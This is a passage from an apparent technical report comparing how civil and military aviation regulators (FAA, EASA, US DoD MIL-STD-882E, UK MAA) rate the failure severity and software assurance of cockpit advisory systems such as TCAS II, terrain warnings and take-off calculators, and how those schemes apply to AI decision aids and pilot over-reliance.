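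The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) still calls resolution advisories "recommended" manoeuvres and states that the equipment does not reduce the crew's authority. The BFU's description is more accurate. According to FlightGlobal, it called TCAS II "a semi-automatic system" and said the only procedure after a resolution advisory is to follow it. The term "advisory" now mainly indicates that a pilot flies the manoeuvre, and has little bearing on whether the pilot is free to disagree. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly it instead.

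When procedures require pilots to obey advisories immediately, a manufacturer has little case for crew credit, because it cannot reasonably claim that pilots will reject wrong advisories. Pilots may disobey if complying would endanger the aircraft, but this exception helps only if they have evidence of the danger, and at night or in cloud they may have none.

The *ACAS II Bulletin* (2018) describes an incident in which the crew of an Airbus A319 received a resolution advisory although there was no credible threat. They followed it, as the rules required, and descended 800 feet before TCAS announced that they were clear of the conflict. Investigators traced the false advisory to an anomaly in the way TCAS combined its own radio queries with positions broadcast by other aircraft.

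Despite this duty, crews do not always respond correctly. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) reports frequent cases in European airspace in which crews unintentionally manoeuvred in the wrong direction. It also reports that TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when necessary. Both problems led to a new version of the software, which replaced the confusing spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off".

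### The successor, ACAS X

ACAS Xa, the version of the successor system for large aircraft, chooses manoeuvres using logic that its developers produced by mathematical optimisation, whereas TCAS II follows hand-written rules. The newer system is meant to prevent more collisions with fewer unnecessary alerts. The FAA now permits ACAS Xa in US airspace, and ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* accepts it as an alternative to TCAS II. When Maggard gave his presentation, European rules still required TCAS II, and EASA was working on a change.

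The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa rates incorrect and missing advisories as hazardous and false ones as major. Software that could cause an incorrect or unannounced missing advisory again needs level B. The change in method did not lower the ratings, which makes sense because the pilot still has to follow an instruction to climb or descend. The lower rating for false advisories is also sensible, because an unnecessary manoeuvre can alarm passengers and disrupt other traffic but is less dangerous than a manoeuvre towards an aircraft already on a collision course.

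### Why terrain warnings are only major

A terrain warning can be as urgent as a resolution advisory, since the strongest alert, "pull up", calls for an immediate climb. But for Class A terrain equipment, used on airliners, and Class B, used on many smaller turbine aircraft, the FAA rates false warnings, unannounced loss of function and misleading information as major, one category below a wrong or missing resolution advisory. It rates the same failures as minor for Class C, which is intended for small aircraft that do not have to carry terrain warning equipment.

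These ratings look low, because flying into the ground usually kills everyone on board. Before 1975, commercial jets around the world had about eight such accidents a year, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000). The document does not explain why the failures are not rated higher, but the equipment's design and use suggest some reasons.

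Obeying a false terrain warning is usually safe because the aircraft climbs away from the ground. A misleading terrain display should also do limited harm. The FAA describes the display as a planning tool for spotting problems before an alert occurs, and says it is not for navigation. When an alert occurs, the crew should carry out the procedure before looking at the display.

The classification of a missing terrain warning is harder to explain. The usual argument would be that the warning matters only if the crew have already strayed towards high ground despite their charts, altimeters and the minimum altitudes used by controllers. The same is largely true of TCAS II, because air traffic control and the pilots' lookout must normally fail before a missing resolution advisory can lead to a collision. For TCAS II, the FAA kept the severity at hazardous and accounted for those safeguards by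 relaxing the probability requirement. For terrain warning, it may have used similar safeguards to reduce the severity itself, which lowers the required software level from B to C.

The FAA's 2000 circular also loosened the probability limits for terrain warning, allowing each of the three failures a probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for the installed system, ten times the usual limit for a major condition. The difference between the two systems may be partly historical, since the Brazilian collision prompted the FAA to re-examine silent failures of TCAS, and no similar review of terrain warning seems to have followed.

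If a terrain warning and a TCAS resolution advisory occur at the same time, the terrain warning takes priority and TCAS switches to showing traffic without recommending a manoeuvre. A false terrain warning could therefore suppress a correct resolution advisory, and engineers who assessed each system alone might miss this. An AI aid that ranked or filtered other alerts would create the same problem on a larger scale.

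### Take-off figures from a tablet

An electronic flight bag (EFB) is a tablet or other computer that replaces the paper manuals, charts and performance tables that pilots used to carry. Before departure, pilots enter the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather into a performance application, which calculates the take-off thrust and speeds, including the speed at which to raise the nose. They then transfer these figures to the aircraft's own systems.

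The FAA's 2017 circular, AC 120-76D, and the European Union's air operations rules both divide EFB applications into Type A, whose failure would have no safety effect, and Type B, whose failure would be minor at worst. A function with more severe failure effects does not qualify as an EFB application and has to go through aircraft certification.

Both regulators treat take-off performance calculators as Type B, so if a tablet gives the crew a thrust setting that is too low, the failure counts as minor. This is odd because misleading thrust gauges are rated catastrophic, and either failure may lead the crew to run off the runway.

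Emirates flight 407 came close to that outcome at Melbourne on 20 March 2009. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the first officer had entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes into the EFB instead of 362.9 tonnes, so the application calculated thrust and speeds that were too low. The Airbus A340, with 275 people on board, struck its tail on the runway and left the ground only after passing the runway's end, where it hit a light and navigation antennas. The captain had applied full thrust just before lift-off, and the crew returned to land safely.

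The Bureau identified 31 accidents and incidents between 1989 and mid-2009 that involved wrong take-off performance figures, although not all the figures came from EFBs. One was fatal. In October 2004, a Boeing 747 freighter crashed while taking off from Halifax, Canada, killing its seven crew. Canadian investigators concluded that the crew had probably used the much lower weight from their previous departure to calculate take-off performance.

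At Melbourne the application calculated correctly from a wrong number, so the error was human. It is less clear whether the error at Halifax was human, because the investigators thought the laptop program might have restored the old weight without the crew noticing. A program that replaces a current figure with an old one without warning makes such a mistake more likely, even if the crew should have checked. Classification under the European rules covers the effects of an application's misuse as well as its malfunction, so it should include entry errors even when the software has no fault.

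Errors in the software itself need a separate defence. In December 2005 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 ran off a snowy runway at Chicago Midway and hit a car, killing a child. The crew had used an onboard computer to check whether they could stop. The calculation assumed prompt use of reverse thrust, and the pilots did not know how heavily the result depended on that. The main cause was their delay in using reverse thrust, but US investigators listed the program's design as a contributing factor because it did not show the pilots assumptions critical to their decision.

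The best argument for a minor rating is that crews have time to check take-off figures. Under European guidance, each pilot should do the calculation independently and then compare results. If one pilot types a weight of 262.9 and the other types 362.9, the two answers will differ. But the answers will agree and still be wrong if the application contains a design error or both pilots copy the same wrong weight from another document. Two screens fed by one AI model can agree on a wrong answer in the same way.

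### The rule behind the ratings

The three systems differ most in how much opportunity the crew have to question the advice.

| | TCAS II resolution advisory | Terrain warning | Take-off calculator on an EFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to comply | Follow at once unless it would endanger the aircraft | Climb at once after the strongest alert | None, but crews normally use the figures once they have checked them |
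| Time to check | 15 to 35 seconds | Usually seconds | Usually minutes, before departure |
| Independent sources | Air traffic control and the view outside, often unusable in the time | Charts, altimeters and air traffic control, mostly useful before the alert | The load sheet and a second calculation |
| Who bears the error | The rules protect a crew who comply, and a crew who refuse take responsibility | Crews are expected to climb first and investigate afterwards | The pilots, who enter and accept the figures |
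| Undetected wrong output | Hazardous | Major for airliners | Minor at most |

Regulators seem to rate the three systems by what a crew would do with the output, and then allow for whatever else might prevent an accident. The rating is highest where the crew must act at once and a wrong instruction can steer them into danger. It is lower for terrain warning, where a false alert normally sends the aircraft away from danger, and lowest where regulators expect the crew to check the answer. The worst possible outcome does not determine the rating, since an undetected error in any of the three could contribute to an accident that kills everyone on board. The name does not determine it either, since a wrong resolution "advisory" is rated above minor.

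This rule is inferred from a handful of systems, and missing terrain warnings fit it badly. It also depends on whether pilots actually make the checks expected of them. The FAA assumes that pilots will obey TCAS II and requires level B software for it. Regulators assume that pilots will check the output of take-off calculators, but the accidents show that they sometimes don't. An AI airport adviser would leave pilots a similar amount of time for checking as a take-off calculator does, so a manufacturer might cite the EFB rules as a precedent for a minor rating. But pilots can compare a take-off weight with the load sheet in a few seconds, and they have no equivalent document for checking a recommended airport.

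## Military system safety: severity combined with the software's role

Judging from a few examples, civil ratings of cockpit advisories seem to reflect how much chance the crew have to question the output. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) makes a similar allowance explicitly. Engineers rate the worst result of a failure and the software's degree of control separately. A matrix then combines the two ratings to determine how thoroughly the developer must analyse and test the software.

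Revision E still appears to be in force, with one amendment. DeLuca and Vega's Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), reported that Change 1, issued in September 2023, dealt with harm to civilians. It also reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that the Air Force would prepare a revision F only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version. The categories and matrix described below come from the 2012 text.

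### Severity in a single-seat aircraft

The military categories describe mishaps, meaning events that cause unintentional death, injury, damage or loss.

| Severity category | Death or injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
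| Marginal | Harm that costs someone at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Harm that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

Any one of these results puts a mishap in the category, and each category also has a threshold for environmental damage.

A single death is catastrophic on the military scale. The civil scale sets the threshold at two deaths, so the death of a single-seat fighter's pilot would not meet it. The loss of the fighter would still normally be catastrophic on the civil scale, because the aircraft could not continue flying and land safely.

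The civil terms fit worse when the harm occurs outside the aircraft. Suppose an AI aid labels a friendly fighter as hostile, and the pilot shoots it down, killing the other pilot. The aircraft carrying the aid is undamaged and one person is dead, which points to a hazardous rating on the civil scale but is catastrophic on the military scale. If the other pilot ejected unhurt, the civil scale would offer little guidance because it doesn't account for lost equipment. The military rating would still be catastrophic if the loss came to $10 million.

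The civil workload criteria are another poor fit, because combat may overload a fighter pilot when every system is working.

The word "unintentional" makes the military definition of a mishap unclear for some combat deaths. If an aid fails to detect an incoming missile and the pilot dies, the enemy intended the death. The definition leaves open whether the death is a mishap to which the aid contributed or a combat loss outside the safety assessment.

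The top severity category starts at one death or $10 million in losses, so almost any failure that could bring down a fighter belongs in it. Severity therefore does little to distinguish one function from another, and the distinction has to depend mostly on the software's role.

### The five software control categories

For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability to assign a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. A designated official may then accept the risk. Even a catastrophic mishap with a probability below one in a million remains a medium risk. Under the civil method, the manufacturer instead has to meet a fixed limit for each severity category.

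The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best" to determine, so engineers assign a software control category instead. There are five:

1. **Autonomous** software controls hardware, and nothing can detect and stop a mishap in time.
2. **Semi-autonomous** software controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. The category also includes software that only displays information "requiring immediate operator entity to execute a predetermined action", where a fault or delay would let a mishap happen.
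3. **Redundant fault tolerant** software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent protection against each hazardous condition. The category also includes software that generates "information of a safety-critical nature used to make critical decisions", again with several independent protections.
4. **Influential** software gives the operator "information of a safety-related nature" to use in making decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap.
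5. Software with **no safety impact** neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information.

The matrix combines the severity category and the control category into a software criticality index from 1 (most rigorous) to 5. The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the minimum analysis and testing required. For a catastrophic hazard, autonomous and semi-autonomous software get index 1, redundant fault tolerant software gets 2, influential software gets 3, and software with no safety impact gets 5. For a critical hazard, semi-autonomous software gets 2, redundant fault tolerant software gets 3, and influential software gets 4.

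The table below places a hypothetical AI terrain aid for a single-seat fighter in each category in turn. In each of the first four rows, the worst outcome is that the fighter hits the ground and the pilot dies.

| What the aid does | Control category | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies the escape manoeuvre itself, with no time for anyone to stop a wrong one | Autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
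| Tells the pilot to pull up at once | Semi-autonomous | 1 | The same |
| Recommends a low-level route, while several independent systems would reveal a mistake | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth safety testing |
| Shades high ground on a planning map that the pilot does not need in order to stay clear of it | Influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
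| Replays the route after landing | No safety impact | 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category |

In the first two rows, an instruction that the pilot must obey immediately needs as much work as software that flies the aircraft, so advice does not always need less assurance than control. The civil rating of TCAS II is based on similar reasoning, although its software needs only level B.

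The required work decreases in the next two rows because someone or something is more likely to stop the error. The classification in the last row is harmless if the aid really runs only on the ground. But software in this category gets index 5 whatever the severity, so wrongly claiming that an aid has no safety impact removes all the safety work.

If a program does not do the required work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. The program manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the equipment's users must agree before an official accepts a high or serious risk, but not a medium one. If a program wrongly assigns index 3 instead of 2 to an aid with a catastrophic hazard, and then skips the work, an official can accept the risk without that representative's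 agreement.

Programs may adapt the tables with approval, so the same label can mean different things in different programs. A U.S. Air Force supplement for its Arnold test complex calls a risk "medium" where the standard calls it "serious". An optional appendix to the standard advises that an adapted software matrix require at least as much work as the original.

### Finding the right category for a decision aid

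A cue to fire does not fit neatly into any of the five categories. It may require immediate action, which suggests the semi-autonomous category. But that category is defined by action "for mitigation or control over a mishap", such as pulling up to avoid the ground. Firing at a wrongly identified aircraft causes the mishap, so a developer could say the definition does not apply.

The next category, redundant fault tolerant, covers information used in critical decisions, but only if there are several independent protections. An identification model like the one on the F-35 might qualify if other sensors and procedures would expose its errors. If the pilot's other displays depend on the same data, the aid does not meet the definition. The standard has no default for this case. Moving the aid up to semi-autonomous seems sounder, since it lacks the independent protections that would justify less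 work.

Read strictly, the definitions don't allow an aid to be classed as influential if its wrong advice could kill someone. Influential software provides "safety-related" information, and the Department of Defense reserves that term for marginal and negligible mishaps. Information that could lead to a catastrophic mishap is "safety-critical". A developer might still prefer to move the aid down to influential because a pilot who ignores the cue and holds fire causes no mishap, but this is the "advisory only" argument in military terms, and the strict reading rules it out.

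Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) reach the same result in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They treat "redundant fault tolerant" as the lowest category available to software that gives safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. However, the matrix has an entry for influential software with a catastrophic hazard, which would have no use under the strict reading. The appendix also mentions software defects that influence a catastrophic mishap. Two competent engineers could therefore give the same aid different indices, and the less demanding index would not require the developer to analyze the design.

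### Is the software's role a fair measure?

The software's role is a reasonable substitute for the chance that somebody stops an error. A pilot has no time to intervene when software moves the controls in a fraction of a second, but has plenty when it suggests a route ten minutes ahead. Engineers can also determine the role from the design, while nobody can yet say reliably how often pilots would follow wrong advice.

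The method also has the advantage of limiting how much the pilot's presence can reduce the work. In civil practice, crew credit lowers the severity category. The armed services' guide to applying the standard, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), has engineers rate each function by the worst severity its failure could have before any mitigation. The pilot counts only towards the control category. A catastrophic hazard therefore stays catastrophic in the records, where a reviewer can see it, and an aid that could contribute to it needs index 3 work even if its control category is only "influential".

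However, engineers assign the software's role before pilots have used the aid, based on what the design leaves to the pilot. In the Hamburg experiment, the aid left the decision to pilots who were in no hurry, yet most of those given only recommendations followed its bad advice.

The matrix also doesn't account for an aid's track record. Two route planners with the same role get the same control category, even if pilots have stopped checking the more reliable one.

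The appendix to the standard helps engineers rate the risk from a software defect by counting the remaining safeguards. If one "independent functioning interlock or human action" remains between the defect and a catastrophic or critical hazard, the risk is serious. With two it is medium, and with three it is low. A pilot's decision can therefore count as much as a physical lock on a weapon. The wording leaves unclear whether "independent" applies to the human action as well as the interlock. If it does, a pilot who relies on the aid should not count as a safeguard.

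The Department of Defense trusts people less as a safeguard when it ranks ways of reducing risk. Redesign comes first, followed by engineered features and then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the department advises programs not to depend on them alone for a catastrophic or critical hazard. A developer would be ignoring this advice if their only justification for putting a firing cue in a lower category were that pilots learn to double-check it.

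### Whether reliance can move an aid up a category

None of the five definitions mentions reliance, but the text gives an engineer two grounds for considering it. The first is that a control category is defined by the software's autonomy, authority and fault tolerance "in context with its system behavior", and a system includes its personnel. If pilots do whatever an aid recommends, the system behaves much as it would if the aid were in control.

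A second reason to reclassify the aid is that the redundant fault tolerant category requires independent protections. The developer may have counted the pilot's own check of the route as one of them. If experience shows that pilots have stopped checking, that protection is gone, and the aid may no longer meet the category's definition.

Evidence that pilots rely on an aid does not automatically trigger a review of its control category, so somebody has to make the case for one. The standard's section on software calls for such a review when older software becomes part of a larger group of systems. After a system enters service, the program office must also consider mishap data and changes in the system's users and missions, and an official must accept any increase in risk. That process could raise the recorded risk without changing the control category, because the matrix does not take likelihood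 into account.

The services' guide is a little more helpful. Its tasks for systems in service include a search for new hazards arising from "operational usage". It also has analysts look for hidden functions by comparing what a system is documented to do with what they think it can do. This comparison is aimed at undocumented features, especially in commercial components. An analyst could also compare documented use with actual use, and check whether pilots are steering by a terrain map that the documents describe as a planning tool.

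### What the Navy and Army propose for machine learning

Index 1 requires analysis of the code, which is a practical problem for trained models. Engineers can read conventional code and test its decisions one by one, but a neural network's behaviour depends on values learned in training. Nagy and Sivapragasam, writing for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, concluded that developers probably could not complete the index 1 work for a machine-learning function. Testing every possible input would take too long even for most small systems.

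The study used an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages. A neural network recognises the recipient from a side profile, and delivery to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap. Engineers could assign the severity, control category and index in the usual way, whether or not a function used machine learning, but the work that the index then required was difficult.

Nagy and Sivapragasam made six recommendations, three of which apply when engineers first analyse the functions:

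- Identify functions built from approximate data or from a sample of the possible cases, and check that there is enough training data for the chosen method.
- Ask whether conventional software could do the job instead.
- Justify the function's autonomy by documenting whether a human or a conventional system could check it. If neither can, document the model's weaknesses, where its training data came from and whether outsiders will review them.

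The other three concern the later analysis of each subsystem. They cover how to organise it, what corrupted inputs could do to the model, and how well the training data match conditions in service.

The aim is to reduce the software's control until it reaches the redundant fault tolerant category. For a catastrophic hazard, that changes the index from 1 to 2 and removes the requirement for the code analysis that developers cannot do. This is sensible if the added check is a conventional system using separate data. If the check is a pilot who relies on the aid, the program gives up an analysis for little protection. Index 2 still requires analysis of the architecture and design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list several open questions, including what such analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

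*Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022), a later symposium paper, put these questions into an AI development plan that a program could require from its contractor. The contractor would have to explain why a function needs its level of autonomy rather than a lower one, and document any human oversight or technical guards. This puts more pressure on developers who want more autonomy than on the developer of a decision aid, which starts with little. The questions on autonomy also do not cover how often the human would catch a wrong output.

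The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun revising its rules for software, including the criteria for severity, control and rigour (Mutuel, 2024). In the office's briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel said current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. The office expected to assess AI systems ranging from those that assist human decisions to those that make decisions a human can override.

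Mutuel also recommends adding system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that can find hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Analysts look at each action by a person or machine that controls part of the system. They ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take the action, takes it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. They then look for reasons the controller might do this, including training, doctrine and culture.

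STPA suits decision aids because it includes the pilot's action in the analysis from the start. For a firing cue, analysts would begin with a pilot shooting at a friendly aircraft and ask what could lead a pilot to do so. Obvious causes include a believable but wrong identification and a habit of trusting the aid. Both would remain in the analysis even if the aid were called advisory. However, STPA does not itself determine how much rigour the software needs, and Mutuel describes such methods as an avenue and not a complete solution.

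### British rules

The American approach has partly European roots. The software section of *MIL-STD-882E* draws on NATO guidance for munitions software and on a US handbook (Smith, 2012). British public documents on military AI differ in how clearly they include advice.

The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* explicitly covers decision support, including AI that develops courses of action, suggests mission tactics or divides tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces. An aid for a fighter pilot would fall within its scope even if it controlled nothing.

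The Military Aviation Authority's (MAA) guidance is less clear about decision aids. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) gives the spread of AI in decision support tools as one reason for the notice, but it concerns safety-critical systems with "direct influence on the flight path", propulsion or safety features. A developer could argue that a recommendation influences the flight path only indirectly, through the pilot. That argument might reduce the rigour the American scheme requires of an aid, but it could exclude the aid from the MAA guidance altogether.

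For uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification, British regulators rely less on the software's role. Under a later notice (MAA, 2025), they match scrutiny to the risk to other people's lives, the aircraft's technical characteristics and its intended use. A similar approach to cockpit aids would start with who could die if the pilot followed wrong advice. But an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board, so the rule was not written to decide how much credit to give a pilot's judgement.

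## How the new aviation rules for AI treat advice

Most of the civil and military schemes described so far were written for conventional equipment and software. Civil authorities are now preparing rules for systems that contain trained models, and they have to decide whether an AI function needs less assurance when it only advises. EASA's guidance bases the assurance level on the severity of a failure, as in conventional certification, so a function does not get a lower level just because it is advisory. The function's role determines which other requirements apply. But the severity rating depends on what engineers assume pilots will do with wrong advice, and EASA's limits on trained models give manufacturers a stronger reason to assume that pilots will catch it.

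### The European texts and their status

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. The paper describes what EASA is likely to expect from manufacturers. It isn't binding, but EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

EASA began the formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the rulemaking will eventually amend the regulations on initial airworthiness and air operations, which govern the approval of cockpit equipment and its use by airlines. A further proposal will connect the specifications to those regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*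 (2025) reported that this proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's account of its recent work, written for a conference in September 2026, lists NPA 2025-07 but no successor.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds guidance on advanced automation and more AI techniques, including symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. In September EASA still called it a proposed issue, so Issue 02 remained the latest final version.

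### AI level and criticality

EASA's AI levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work. At Level 1, the system assists, and the person makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1A covers human augmentation, and Level 1B covers help with choosing decisions or actions. At Level 2 (human-AI teaming), the system can also select and carry out actions, while the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

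The German airport adviser would fit Level 1B. If EASA's levels applied to Centaur, its cue to fire would also fit Level 1B, but its control of the Gripen would be at least Level 2.

The safety assessment determines how critical a system is. Applicants start with a functional hazard assessment and can then use the ordinary industry methods, ARP4754B and ARP4761, to allocate an assurance level. A Level 1 aid can therefore need more assurance than a Level 2 system. For example, one of EASA's example applications suggests radio frequencies to pilots. This frequency aid and the airport adviser might both be Level 1B, but a wrong frequency will usually just make the crew repeat a call, while a wrong airport could lead to deaths. A Level 2 system that adjusted the cabin lighting might need less assurance than either.

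The AI level is close to a function's nominal role, and in Issue 02 it affects only some parts of the framework.

| Part of the framework | Does the AI level affect it? | Does criticality affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and ethics assessments | No, every application needs them | No, every application needs them |
| Assurance level | No | Yes |
| EASA's initial limit on the use of trained models | No | Yes |
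| Depth of AI assurance, human factors and risk mitigation work | Yes | Yes |

The last row means that an advisory role can still reduce the total work. This is reasonable for objectives about sharing control, because a Level 1 aid has no control to share. It would be harder to justify for objectives about whether users notice errors, because a pilot can miss an error in advice as easily as one in an automatic action.

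In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that NPA 2025-07 classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as "an additional criterion" for adjusting the assurance requirements. EASA also told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and keeps the strongest safety measures for the most critical uses, which suggests that low authority alone does not justify reduced assurance. A manufacturer could still read the classification as permission to reduce the assurance of anything with little authority. The next proposal could remove the doubt by stating that a Level 1 aid's worst undetected error determines its assurance level.

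### A limit that makes the severity rating matter more

EASA will initially restrict trained models to less critical uses. For supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, it will not accept AI components that contain software or hardware items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, it will accept only level D. EASA explains that experience is limited and that applicants do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels.

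The limit also applies to advice. If a wrong recommendation would be hazardous, the aid needs level B, and EASA would initially not allow a trained model to produce that recommendation. The manufacturer also may not lower the level of an item inside the AI component, though it sometimes can with conventional designs. It would have to change the architecture, perhaps by having an independent conventional part catch the error.

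EASA's limit gives the severity rating more influence than it has for conventional software. Moving a failure condition from hazardous to major normally removes only a few software objectives. For a model trained by supervised learning, the same change could decide whether the manufacturer can use the model. Crew credit is the easiest argument for the change, so how strict the limit is depends on how closely crew credit is scrutinized.

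The limit could favour information over instructions, as the example of a traffic detection system shows. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quotes Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that the agency might certify such a system early in 2026. The FAA's draft standard for traffic radar rates wrong data as major, which corresponds to level C. If EASA did the same, a trained model that only showed traffic would be within the limit. But if the model also told the pilot to climb or descend, the precedent would be TCAS II, whose software needs level B, so a trained model could not be used. The pilot would still do the flying with either system, and both could be Level 1.

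### What EASA adds to the safety assessment

EASA wants AI to be at least as safe as an equivalent conventional system, and it adds several steps to the usual safety assessment. Applicants have to define how they will measure the model's performance, identify sources of uncertainty, and establish how the model could fail and how to detect the failure. They also have to deal with inputs from outside the operational domain, the conditions they designed the system for.

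Checking for unfamiliar inputs can make wrong advice less dangerous. Suppose the airport adviser's developers trained it only on flights with working brakes, and an aircraft then loses part of its braking. If the aid detects that this is outside its domain and alerts the crew, they lose the advice but know it is unavailable. EASA notes that such monitoring can be fairly simple for tables of data but much harder for images or language. Monitoring also can't catch a wrong recommendation in conditions the developers intended the aid to handle.

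Another addition is an estimate of how often the model will fail, which engineers do not make for conventional software. EASA says that when a safety assessment has to be quantitative, the performance measurements should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each type of model failure. One possible method starts with the error on the data used in development, called the in-sample error. Engineers then allow for how much worse the model may perform on new data, which is the generalisation gap:

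*E*<sub>out</sub> ≤ *E*<sub>in</sub> + generalisation gap

Suppose the airport adviser ranked an unsafe airport first in two of every 10,000 cases used in development, and engineers could show that the gap was no more than one in 10,000. The estimate for new cases would be up to three in 10,000. If crews needed one recommendation per 1,000 flight hours, dangerous advice could appear up to

3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁷

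times per flight hour. This would meet the limit for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁵, but not the limit for a hazardous one, 10⁻⁷.

EASA cautions that these errors are averages. A model that handles ordinary diversions well could have a low average error even if it handles rare ones badly. The calculation also gives only the rate of dangerous advice, not the chance that a crew will follow it. EASA accepts that connecting machine-learning probabilities with safety analysis still needs research.

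### Where over-reliance belongs

EASA treats over-reliance mainly as a human factors problem. Waller's ethics assessment slide in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* has a note that over-reliance has been "pushed to" human factors for AI. In Issue 02, the human factors part of the guidance covers explanations for users, human-AI teaming, interface design and the management of errors and failures.

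Specialists in these subjects are well placed to reduce over-reliance by improving displays and procedures. But the depth of human factors work depends partly on criticality. If a failure condition is rated minor because of an untested assumption about crews, the rating could again reduce the work that would have tested that assumption.

Engineers could still consider reliance in the safety assessment, because EASA keeps the usual step of defining and validating assumptions. However, the steps EASA adds for AI concern the model, its inputs and its failures, so an applicant could complete them without observing how any pilot responds to wrong advice.

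After a system enters service, EASA expects a continuous safety assessment based on operational data and reported events. This assessment could reveal growing reliance if operators also recorded what crews did before accepting advice. Incident reports alone would probably not show it, because crews who accept correct advice without checking it have nothing to report.

### Matching assurance to reliance

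EASA has since linked reliance more directly to assurance. In its paper for the September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that assurance effort should match the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". It applied the idea to AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool needs qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose, if safety-related work depends on output that nobody has fully and independently verified. Riskier uses call for stronger evidence. The tool may not need qualification if its users verify the output in this way.

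The same test would work well in the cockpit. A crew who read the airport adviser's ranking and find it plausible have not verified it fully or independently. Calculating the landing distance from the flight manual would verify one part of it. A manufacturer that wanted less assurance for the aid would have to show that crews did this every time, whatever the design documents called the function.

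But EASA has not extended the test to cockpit aids, and a conference paper has no legal force. The paper also does not explain how to measure the degree of reliance. A manufacturer could interpret it as the reliance the designers intended, which would be low for an "advisory only" function. EASA's other remarks count against that reading. It says putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

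### Credit for making flying safer

The proposed Issue 03 may give manufacturers another way to obtain a lower assurance level. According to a blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA proposes to reduce the required level by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

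An aid would not qualify for this reduction just because it is advisory. But many decision aids could apply for it, since an aid can reduce mistakes overall while sometimes misleading its users, as the one Skitka studied did.

An aid that helps crews on average can still fail severely. An airport adviser might save hundreds of crews from poor choices and still send one to a runway that is too short. The benefit may also shrink if crews stop checking the advice. If EASA adopts the idea, it should therefore require evidence from crews who have used the aid long enough to form habits.

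### The FAA's roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is much more general than EASA's concept paper. It sets out principles for later work, such as introducing AI gradually and distinguishing systems that finish learning before entering service from those that keep learning. It doesn't assign assurance levels to types of function, so it doesn't allow a lower level for systems that only advise. A manufacturer seeking FAA approval for an AI aid would still have to classify its failures by the ordinary method, including the conditions for crew credit.

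Industry is writing the detailed methods. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee in 2019 to prepare a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December.

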